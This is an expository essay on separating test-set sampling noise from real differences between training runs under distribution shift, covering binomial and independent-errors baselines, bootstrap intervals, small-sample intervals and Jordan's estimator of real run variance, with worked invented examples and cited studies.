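# Test-set noise and real differences between training runs under distribution shift

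## What varies between runs, and what a test score samples

A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over many passes through labelled examples until the network's outputs fit the labels. Repeating the training from different random numbers produces a different network. These networks usually score almost the same on data like the training data, but their scores can differ widely on other kinds of data.

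D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on labelled photographs from ImageNet, changing only the source of randomness. Accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Language models show a similar pattern on HANS, a test designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. The pattern persists in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, made six fine-tuned versions of an existing speech recogniser by training it further on new data. The share of words they got wrong varied by 0.04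 points across the six versions on held-out audiobook recordings like those used in training, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a crowdsourced speech collection.

The copies may have learned different things, with differences that appear only on unfamiliar data. Much of the spread in their scores may also come from the test, which could have too few examples, examples that resemble one another, or a single odd source of data. Both explanations can be true, so the useful question is how much of the spread each accounts for.

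### Seeds and runs

A recipe is the non-random part of a training procedure: the training data, the network's design, the settings and the number of steps. A run is one complete training by a recipe. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and it determines the run's random choices. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, lists three such choices for image classifiers: the initial weights (the network's numbers before training), the order of the examples, and augmentation (the random flipping, shifting and masking of training images). Some recipes add dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. A run's learned solution is the function from inputs to outputs that it produces.

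Long training amplifies any small difference between runs to about the same final size, so the random choices don't each add their own share of the spread. Jordan tested the three choices separately by fixing two and varying the other. After a single pass through the data, any one source alone gave 25–40% less variation than all three together. After 64 passes, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying everything. After 128 passes, pairs of networks that differed only in having one weight multiplied by 1.001 before training disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds.

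It makes little sense to call one set of initial weights good on its own, because how well it does depends on the data order it is combined with. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, then recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten of them. A run's original score predicted neither how its weights would do with another data order nor how its data order would do with other weights.

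The training recipe also affects what the seed controls. Ginjala and colleagues started all six runs from identical weights, so the runs differed only in data order, dropout and some uncontrolled hardware effects. They expected this to reduce the spread compared with training from scratch.

### The three things a score samples

A distribution here is the process that produces examples, such as people posting photographs online. Distribution shift means the test examples come from a different process than the training examples. Researchers create it by altering existing data (pixelation, artificial snow), collecting new data under different rules, or changing the instrument, such as the type of camera. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data drawn the same way as the training data, and shifted accuracy, or out-of-distribution accuracy, is accuracy on data drawn differently.

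Test-set accuracy is the share of examples in one finite test set that a run gets right. True accuracy is the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of examples from the same distribution. A run has a separate true accuracy for each distribution, such as one for photographs and another for pencil sketches. Test-set accuracy equals true accuracy on average over all the test sets that could be drawn from the distribution, but on any particular test set the two differ by some amount.

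A reported score depends on which training runs, test examples and domains were sampled. The runs are a few of all those the recipe could produce, the examples are drawn from a distribution, and the one or more domains, such as hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, come from a wider population of domains. The invented scores below show the effect of each sample. Three runs that score alike on ordinary photographs each classify four sketches and four night photographs. A 1 marks a right answer.

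| Run | Sketches 1–4 | Sketch score | Night photos 1–4 | Night score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 0 | 75% | 0 1 0 0 | 25% |
| B | 0 0 1 1 | 50% | 1 1 0 1 | 75% |
| C | 0 1 0 0 | 25% | 1 1 0 0 | 50% |

The recipe averages 50% on sketches. A team that had trained only runs A and B would have reported 62.5%, and a team that had trained only B and C would have reported 37.5%.

A beats B two to nothing on the first two sketches, but B beats A two to one on the last two. With four sketches, the ranking depends on which examples the test's builder happened to find.

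*Domains.* Run A is the best run on sketches and the worst on night images. Testing on more sketches would measure its lead there more precisely, but would not show that it does worst at night.

The luck of the examples comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. The first shifts every run's score equally. No run gets night photo 3 right, so replacing it with a picture as easy as night photo 2, which every run gets right, would raise all three scores by 25 points and leave the gaps between them unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that retraining with new seeds and testing on the same questions cannot reveal this kind of noise, because every run faces the same questions. The second form changes the gaps. Only B gets sketch 4 right, so including that sketch affects the spread between runs. Jordan proved that, because of this second form, the variance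 between runs on a test set is on average at least as large as the real run variance, which is the variance in true accuracy.

The standard bookkeeping for a single distribution separates the two sources. Write $h$ for a run and $a(h)$ for its true accuracy. Then, over random runs and random test sets,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \mathbb{E}_h[\operatorname{Var}(\text{score} \mid h)] + \operatorname{Var}_h(a(h)).$$

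Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, call the first term evaluation noise and the second training instability. In their wider setting, the training data also change. When only the seed changes, the second term is the real run variance. A larger test set shrinks only the first term.

Ginjala and colleagues measured how unequally each run treated speakers with different accents, as the ratio of the worst group's word error rate to the best group's. When they enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances, the uncertainty interval from sampling utterances became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. A small test set therefore cannot explain the spread between seeds, though six runs give only a rough idea of its size.

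### Four claims about a spread

A researcher who sees runs score differently may want to claim any of the following.

- **The test-set claim:** these runs differ on this exact test set.
- **The distribution claim:** these runs differ in true accuracy on the distribution behind it.
- **The new-domain claim:** these runs would also differ on domains that nobody has tested yet.
- **The recipe claim:** the recipe is unstable, so that further runs of it would differ in true accuracy too.

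Counting is enough to establish the test-set claim if each model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often pick their words at random, in which case one has to average over repeated answers. The test-set claim is the right one when the test set is itself the goal, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory exam whose questions are public.

The choice of examples is a source of noise for the distribution claim. Wang imagines two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The second model did better on those questions, but drawing another hundred would typically change a model's count by about five, so a lead of two is no evidence that one model is better at such questions.

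Enough examples can settle the distribution claim but not the new-domain claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology (2025)* argues that the conditions which let a test score stand for expected error on its own distribution do not support conclusions about a broader task. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat domains as random draws from a population and the number of domains as a separate sample size. Their theorems concern the domains a learner trains on, but the same counting applies to tests, so a tumour detector tested at one new hospital has a sample of one domain, however many slides the hospital supplies. An average over domains can also mislead. As Dwork and colleagues note, an average error of 25% could mean no errors on three quarters of the domains and 100% error on the rest.

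Some evidence suggests that a training run that happens to do well on one kind of image has little advantage on other kinds. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on several shifted image collections. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings (R² = 0.001). The strongest correlation (R² = 0.14) was between ImageNet-Sketch and another collection with many sketch-like pictures. Noise in each test set lowers these R² values, so the true correlations are probably somewhat stronger.

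A claim about a recipe requires measuring the variation between runs, though the same variation is noise for someone who wants to know which of two recipes is better on average. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives two examples that show the difference between evaluating a trained classifier and evaluating a learning procedure. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one trained classifier and needs to know how good that classifier is. A company that sells a junk-mail filter which retrains on each customer's mail ships the learning procedure, so it has to consider every run the procedure might produce.

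A claim about a training recipe also has to specify a distribution. Jordan estimated the real standard deviation between the ImageNet runs at 0.034 points on the distribution behind the ordinary validation photographs and 0.257 points on the distribution behind ImageNet-Sketch. Because the recipe's stability depends on the distribution, Jordan calls instability "in some sense a relative notion".

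Published results seem to contradict each other unless the claims are kept apart. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained 10,000 runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the scores ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The spread did not narrow once training had converged, so Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". Jordan trained 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 and split the test set in two. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points.

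Picard's scores establish the test-set claim, but a scan of seeds on one test set cannot show that some runs are "intrinsically better", which is a claim about the distribution. Picard may still be right about those particular runs, because they were short and Jordan found that shorter trainings do produce runs that are good on both halves. A run's advantage on one test set can also carry over to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds (2026)* examines certified robustness, which counts the test inputs for which small changes provably cannot alter the answer. Runs' scores on two sets of test data had a correlation of 96.3% for one dataset and 45.5% for another.

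### What depends on the answer

Training many times and keeping the best run helps only if the differences between runs are real and a run that does better on the data used for choosing also does better on the data that matter. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The performance of classifiers of the same design varied a good deal with their initial weights. By training many of them, the researchers could find ones that did better on both the validation data and the test data, although every test set was shifted relative to the validation data. The same strategy would have gained almost nothing with Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 runs.

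Another is whether to believe that a new method makes models more robust. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)* points out that concluding recipe B is worse than recipe A because it scored lower assumes that training A again would give the same score. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer (2026)* compares ordinary selection on familiar data with a rule meant to choose training settings that hold up under shift. In 10 of the 12 tasks where the two chose differently, the rule helped under some of the five seeds and hurt under others. Safety measurements also vary between seeds. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency (2025)*, the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82,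 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness well above the base model's level in every case, so the noise made the size of the effect uncertain but not its direction.

Models that score equally on familiar data may not behave equally elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if shift merely made a task harder, identically trained models should show the same defects. They call the alternative underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test leave open which of many equally good solutions a run will find. In the speech experiment, the seed with the lowest error on familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. Yang and Park fine-tuned their 278 models on a new geometry task and tested them on combinations of cities that the fine-tuning data had left out. The models' final training losses lay within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the new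 combinations ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Much of the lower part of that range may be noise, since 216 of the runs stayed within the band that Yang and Park count as no generalisation. But 15 runs reached 0.30 or more, and low training loss did not predict which ones. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of the 15, about as many as 27 runs picked at random would have.

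## How much spread chance alone predicts

Runs with the same true accuracy would still get different scores on a finite test set. To interpret a spread in scores, a researcher first needs to know how large a spread chance alone would produce. The two common ways to calculate this give different answers because one describes how one run's score varies across new test sets, and the other describes how the scores of many runs vary on a single test set.

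### Fresh test sets: the binomial baseline

Take one finished run with true accuracy $p$ and test it on $n$ examples drawn independently from a distribution. Each example acts as a coin flip that comes up "right" with probability $p$. A single flip, scored 1 or 0, has variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent flips add up, so the number of right answers has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that number divided by $n$, which gives it a standard deviation of

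$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The binomial baseline is the standard deviation in accuracy expected from chance alone, if each test image is an independent trial with the same probability of being classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so for a run with 94.4% accuracy the baseline is 0.23 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many images.

The binomial formula describes well how one run's score would vary over fresh test sets. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeatedly drew new training and test examples from their data, retrained, and recorded the scores. In their three classification tasks, the standard deviation of the scores roughly matched the formula's prediction. Changing only the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as redrawing the data.

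Studies of random seeds usually test every run on the same examples. In that case, the binomial baseline overstates the spread that chance alone predicts, because it includes the variation from drawing an easier or harder test set. That variation moves all the scores together and adds nothing to the spread between runs.

### One shared test set: the independent-errors baseline

The calculation for a shared test set starts from the per-example success rate $p_i$, the share of runs that get example $i$ right. Suppose that each example keeps its own success rate, and that getting one example wrong makes a run neither more nor less likely to get another wrong. A run's score is then the average of $n$ coin flips with different biases, and its variance is

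$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The square root of this is the independent-errors baseline. An example contributes nothing to the sum if every run gets it right ($p_i = 1$) or every run gets it wrong ($p_i = 0$). An example that half the runs get right contributes the most, 0.25.

A line of algebra connects the two baselines. If $\bar p$ is the average of the success rates, then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n} - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n},$$

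where $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ is the variance of the success rates across the examples. The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The subtracted term is the luck of drawing easy or hard examples, which a shared test set removes. The independent-errors variance can therefore never exceed the binomial one, and the two are equal only when every example is equally hard.

The difference can be large. Each of the invented test sets below has 100 examples and an average accuracy of 90%, so the binomial baseline is 3.0 points for all of them.

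| Make-up of the test set | Independent-errors baseline |
|---|---|
| 100 examples that 90% of runs get right | 3.0 points |
| 80 that every run gets right, 20 that half the runs get right | 2.2 points |
| 90 that every run gets right, 10 that every run gets wrong | 0 points |

Jordan tested the independence assumption on 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 runs, whose average accuracy was 94.42%. Independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The binomial baseline of 0.23 points overstates the variance by a factor of about 2.5. The assumption also predicted how often runs would get both images in a pair right. In one pair, 36.2% of runs got the first image right and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five missed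 the prediction by more than two percentage points.

Independence has to be tested, because it may not hold. When Jordan stopped training after four passes through the data, the standard deviation expected under independence was 0.22 points, but the observed one was 0.56. The excess suggests real differences between runs.

The binomial variance can also be much larger than the variance between runs of a language model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language model BERT from different seeds and released them with their answers on several tasks. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, used those answers to compare the two variances. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the binomial variance was 3.6 times the variance between runs.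 On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was 2.9 times as large. All 25 runs classified 82% of the SST-2 examples correctly, so their accuracy could differ only on the remaining 18%.

The binomial baseline is still useful as an upper limit. It can be calculated from the average accuracy and test-set size, which most papers report, whereas calculating success rates requires every run's answer to every example. If the observed spread is clearly above the binomial baseline, independent errors cannot explain it. For the pixelated photographs of D'Amour and colleagues, with 50,000 test images, the baseline is 0.18 points, about a thirteenth of the 2.4 points they observed. For the ordinary photographs it is 0.19 points, above the observed 0.11. A spread below the limit could be all luck or partly real, and distinguishing the two requires the individual answers.

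If three of five runs get an example right, 0.6 is only a rough estimate of its success rate. Plugging such estimates into the formula makes the baseline too small on average. Multiplying the variance by $R/(R-1)$, where $R$ is the number of runs, corrects this bias. The correction raises the variance by 25% for five runs and by a negligible amount for thousands.

### A shortcut that depends on calibration

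For two-class tasks, Jordan found a way to predict the chance spread from the error rate alone. It relies on class-wise calibration. If the runs are calibrated as a group, 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" really are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage and class. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this property and found that networks trained from different seeds come close to it on standard image tests.

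If the property holds and real run variance is negligible, the expected variance between runs on a shared test set is

$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

To see why, we can call the two classes positive and negative and group the examples by the share $q$ of runs that label them positive. By calibration, a share $q$ of the examples in each group are positive. A run mislabels a positive example with probability $1-q$ and a negative one with probability $q$, so the group's error rate is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. Each example's success rate $p_i$ is either $q$ or $1-q$, depending on its true class, so $p_i(1-p_i) = q(1-q)$, which is half the group's error rate. Averaging over all the groups and dividing by $n$ gives the formula.

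For a two-class test with 1,000 examples and a 10% error rate, the shortcut gives a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for the binomial baseline. Jordan tested the shortcut on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a positive and a negative group. Its predictions fitted the observed standard deviations with an R² of 0.996, and their mean squared error against the observed variances was 70 times smaller than the binomial baseline's.

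With $k$ classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance, the error rate divided by $nk$. The limit is loose, and for the ten-class CIFAR-10 runs it gives a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points, half of what Jordan observed.

Calibration depends on both the runs and the test distribution, so runs that are calibrated on familiar data may not be on shifted data. Jiang and colleagues tested for this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. If runs are class-wise calibrated, two of them should give different labels about as often as one of them makes a mistake. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, this roughly held in most combinations of training and test style. It failed when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

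Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration gets worse as runs disagree more, even on data from the training distribution. Calibration got markedly worse when classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. They also object that the approach is circular, because checking calibration on a new distribution requires labels from that distribution.

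The shortcut can overstate or understate the role of luck when its assumptions fail, as an invented example shows. Two shifted test sets each have 1,000 examples, two classes and a 30% error rate, so the shortcut predicts a spread of 1.22 points for both. On the first, every run mislabels the same 300 examples and gets the rest right, perhaps because all the runs rely on the same misleading cue, so the true spread is zero. On the second, each run has a 70% chance of getting each example right, and chance produces a spread of 1.45 points.

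The independent-errors baseline gives the right answer on both test sets because it uses success rates measured on the shifted examples. It requires labels for those examples and answers from several runs, but not calibration. Jordan applied it to 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, and it closely matched the spread on the ordinary validation photographs and on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected to resemble them. Scores varied more on ImageNet-V2, but that set has only a fifth as many images, which the baseline takes into account. On three strongly shifted collections, the observed spread was clearly larger than the baseline predicted.

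### Resampling with the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the data at hand as a stand-in for the population they came from. The data form a table with a row for each run, a column for each test example, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. To resample the examples, researchers draw $n$ columns at random with replacement, so some columns appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the average score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed averages form an interval. Researchers can resample the columns, the rows or both, and the meaning of the interval depends on which they choose.

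| What is redrawn | What the interval describes |
|---|---|
| Examples only | How the average of these particular runs would vary over fresh test sets |
| Runs only | How the recipe's average on this particular test set would vary if someone trained the same number of new runs |
| Runs and examples | How the average would vary with both new runs and a new test set |

Resampling the examples from a single run reproduces the binomial baseline. With several runs, all three versions give the uncertainty of an average. The spread between runs is a different quantity, calculated directly as the standard deviation of the row averages.

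Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both training runs and test examples. Each repetition draws a set of runs and tests them all on the same resampled examples. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. One method retrained BERT from scratch on text with swapped pronouns, and the other gave existing copies some extra training on such text. They tested 25 runs of each method on 60 occupations. Retraining from scratch left less bias on average. That advantage vanished or reversed in 0.5% of repetitions when they resampled only the runs, in 5.3% when they resampled only the occupations, and in 13.2% when they resampled both, so accounting only for variation between runs would have made weak evidence look strong.

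Resampling only the examples gives an interval that doesn't measure how much runs vary, yet it is often used to judge differences between runs or recipes. It can be too wide or too narrow for that purpose. On SST-2 it was too wide. The error bar for a single run corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92 points, while the standard deviation across runs was only 0.49. It was too narrow for the 1,000-question Greek test in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. The usual error bar for that test is ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 if it is a 95% interval, but three runs of one recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4.

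Knopov and Shvai simulated two recipes with equal true performance to measure the effect of ignoring variation between runs. When runs varied substantially, 95% intervals from resampling only the test examples contained the true difference of zero about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the intervals became narrower but still ignored that variation.

Resampling both runs and examples worked much better, but not always. With two runs per recipe and large differences between runs, the intervals contained the true value 84% of the time. Half the resamples of two runs contain the same run twice, so the bootstrap captures only half the variance it should. With five to eight runs, coverage rose to 94–95%. When differences between runs came mostly from noise on individual examples, the intervals were too wide and contained the true value 98–100% of the time, because resampling rows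 and columns separately counts that noise about three times.

All of these procedures assume that the examples are independent. When examples come in related groups, one has to resample whole groups.

### Small test sets

The usual 95% interval for one run's true accuracy is its score plus or minus 1.96 binomial standard deviations, with the score standing in for $p$. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the test set is small or the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a run gets 18 of 20 examples right, the interval extends from 77% to 103%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval contains only 100%.

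Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often different kinds of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, every bootstrap resample is also all correct, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, just as the usual interval does.

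They recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy $p$ that is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed score, where the standard deviation is calculated from $p$ rather than from the score. The Bayesian method first treats all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the answers. After $s$ right answers out of $n$, this gives a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 18 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. For 20 out of 20, both methods put the lower end at about 84%.

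In their title, Bowyer and colleagues advise against the usual interval below "a few hundred" examples, but they deliberately set no exact cut-off because it depends on the circumstances. There is little reason to look for a cut-off, since the replacement intervals perform no worse on large tests. Small samples also occur inside large benchmarks. A collection of several thousand shifted examples may contain only 30 of a particular kind, and a score for that kind needs a small-sample interval.

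A better interval for one run still describes only how that run's score would vary across fresh test sets. Overlap among the Wilson intervals for ten runs does not show that the runs are equally good, because real differences between runs that share a test set can be much smaller than the width of the intervals.

### Best-minus-worst ranges

Many papers report the gap between the best and the worst run instead of a standard deviation. That gap grows with the number of runs even when nothing about the recipe changes, since each additional run is another chance to set a new high or low. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the expected range is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation:

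| Number of runs | Expected range, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 |

Picard's experiments fit these multiples closely. Fifty ImageNet runs had a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range of 0.44, where the table gives 0.45. For 500 longer CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation was 0.20 and the range was 1.27, against an expected 1.21. For 10,000 shorter CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation was 0.23 and the range was 1.82, against an expected 1.77. About half of the gap between the two CIFAR-10 ranges comes from having twenty times as many of the shorter runs, so comparing the ranges exaggerates how much less stable the shorter training is.

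Comparing ranges can also understate a difference. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compares an 83-point range over 10 runs with Picard's range of about 0.5 points over 50 ImageNet runs, a ratio of about 170. The standard deviations are 28.8 and 0.1 points, a ratio of almost 290. Comparing standard deviations is fairer because they do not depend on the number of runs.

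If a paper reports only a range, dividing that range by the multiple in the table gives a rough standard deviation to compare with a baseline. Suppose ten runs average 80% on a shifted test set of 500 examples. The binomial baseline is 1.8 points, so independent errors could produce an expected range of up to 5.5 points. A reported gap of 5 points between the best and worst run would not be evidence that the runs differ in true accuracy.

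Converting between a range and a standard deviation is unreliable when a few runs fail badly. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The worst network was 8 points below the median, or almost six standard deviations, while a normal distribution would put the worst of 1,000 about 3.2 standard deviations below. When training produces such rare failures, the range depends heavily on whether the sample includes one, and a sample of five or ten runs usually misses the worst of them.

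## Estimating the real differences between runs

When scores spread more widely than the independent-errors baseline, the runs probably differ in true accuracy. Jordan derived a formula that estimates the real run variance from the excess. It requires labels and every run's answer to every example, but only one test set. The real spread is the square root of that variance, in percentage points.

### Deriving the estimator

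Let $c_i(h)$ be 1 if run $h$ gets example $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. A run's score is the average of $n$ such results, and the variance of an average is a sum over all pairs of its parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_h(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}_h(c_i, c_j).$$

The covariance of two examples is positive if runs that get one right tend to get the other right too, and negative if they tend to get the other wrong. In $n$ of the terms, an example is paired with itself, so the covariance is its variance, $p_i(1-p_i)$. Those terms add up to the independent-errors variance. Real differences between runs appear in the other $n(n-1)$ terms, which pair different examples, because a truly better run tends to do better on many examples.

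The average covariance between different examples equals the real run variance. Let $\bar a$ be the recipe's average true accuracy. For a fixed run $h$ and a randomly drawn example, the run's result minus the example's success rate is on average $a(h)-\bar a$, the difference between the run's true accuracy and the recipe's average. For two independently drawn examples, the product of the two differences is on average $(a(h)-\bar a)^2$. Averaging over runs turns the product into the covariance between two random examples, and $(a(h)-\bar a)^2$ into the variance of true accuracy.

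Now write $\sigma^2$ for the real run variance and $v$ for the mean per-example variance, which is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the distribution. Averaging the first equation over all possible test sets gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}_h(\text{score})] = \left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2 + \frac{v}{n}.$$

Solving for $\sigma^2$ and putting the measured values in place of the expected ones gives Jordan's estimator:

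$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\right).$$

The subtraction removes the terms that pair an example with itself, so the estimator equals the average covariance between different examples:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}_h(c_i,c_j).$$

Jordan's appendix gives this second form with a divisor half as large. That would double the answer, because the sum counts each pair twice. The first form is correct as printed. With few runs, both variances in it should use a divisor of $R-1$ rather than $R$.

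The scores of the invented runs A, B and C have the same spread on sketches and on night photographs, but after the subtraction one estimate is positive and the other is negative.

| | Sketches | Night photos |
|---|---|---|
| Results of A, B and C | 1110, 0011, 0100 | 0100, 1101, 1100 |
| Spread of scores | 25 points | 25 points |
| Observed variance | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Independent-errors variance | 0.083 | 0.042 |
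| Estimated real run variance | −0.028 | 0.028 |

Runs tend to get night photos 1 and 4 either both right or both wrong. Run A misses both, and run B gets both right. On the sketches, the runs mostly succeed on different examples.

Exam designers face the same problem, with pupils in place of runs and questions in place of test examples. They define a test's reliability as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* describes the usual approximation, coefficient alpha. Multiplying alpha by the observed variance gives Jordan's estimator exactly. Kuder and Richardson published the version of alpha for right-or-wrong questions in 1937.

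A related formula handles models whose answers are partly random. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find a ball on small maps. An agent chooses its moves partly by chance, so the same agent can succeed on a map once and fail the next time. To separate that noise from the differences between training seeds, Reveron-Fonseca had each agent play every map three more times with its weights fixed. With a single evaluation per map, the formula for the seed variance reduces to Jordan's.

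### Negative estimates

If the runs have equal true accuracy, the observed variance will fall below the baseline about half the time by chance, making the estimate of the real variance negative. Reveron-Fonseca reports negative estimates as zero. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but it biases an average over many test sets upward, because the negative errors no longer cancel the positive ones. If the real variance is zero everywhere, the average comes out at about 0.4 standard errors of a single estimate. It is safer to keep the negative values and give a standard error.

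An estimate far below zero suggests that the runs' errors offset one another. Suppose a test has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and half the runs label everything "cat" while the other half label everything "dog". Every run scores exactly 50%, so the observed variance is zero. But each example has a success rate of one half, so the baseline is positive and the estimate is negative. Fixing the number of examples in each class slightly violates the derivation's assumption that examples are drawn independently.

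Something similar may happen with language models. Wang compared pairs of models that differed in training seed and tested whether each gap in score was larger than chance would produce, given how often the two models disagreed on individual questions. Fewer pairs differed significantly than chance predicts on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage, but more did than chance predicts on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

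### The split-half test

A more direct check is to split the test set in half and see whether the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. If a high score reflects luck with particular examples, it will not carry over to the other half.

The split-half test also provides an estimate of the real run variance, because the covariance between the two half-scores is the average covariance over pairs of examples with one in each half. Averaging this covariance over every equal split gives Jordan's estimator. A single split is less precise because it uses only about half the pairs, but it doesn't use success rates and is easy to plot.

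On CIFAR-10, Jordan found a clear relationship between a run's accuracy on one half of the test set and its accuracy on the other after four passes through the training data. After 64 passes, the relationship had almost disappeared, and the run that scored best on the first half, out of 60,000, was no better than average on the second.

Smaller halves contain more noise, which lowers the correlation between them, so a low correlation does not by itself show that real differences are small. If the halves correlate at $r$, about $2r/(1+r)$ of the variance on the full test set is real. For example, a correlation of 0.5 means that about two thirds of the full-test variance is real.

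### How many runs are needed

Every test example contributes to the baseline, so it is easy to estimate precisely. The observed variance is harder to estimate because each run contributes only one score. Wang simulated five runs on 100 coin-flip questions and estimated the variance between runs both from the five total scores and from the results on each question. The estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate. But the question-level method cannot replace the total scores here. As Wang notes, it is correct only if the seed affects each question independently, which is true of sampled answers but not of training seeds.

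For normally distributed scores, the table shows how uncertain a standard deviation is when it comes from a few runs.

| Number of runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 to 1.05 |

The estimator subtracts a baseline from this uncertain quantity, which makes matters worse when the two are close. With $R$ runs, the standard error of the observed variance is the variance itself times $\sqrt{2/(R-1)}$. If a share $\rho$ of the variance is real, the excess lies two standard errors above zero when

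$$R = 1 + \frac{8}{\rho^2}.$$

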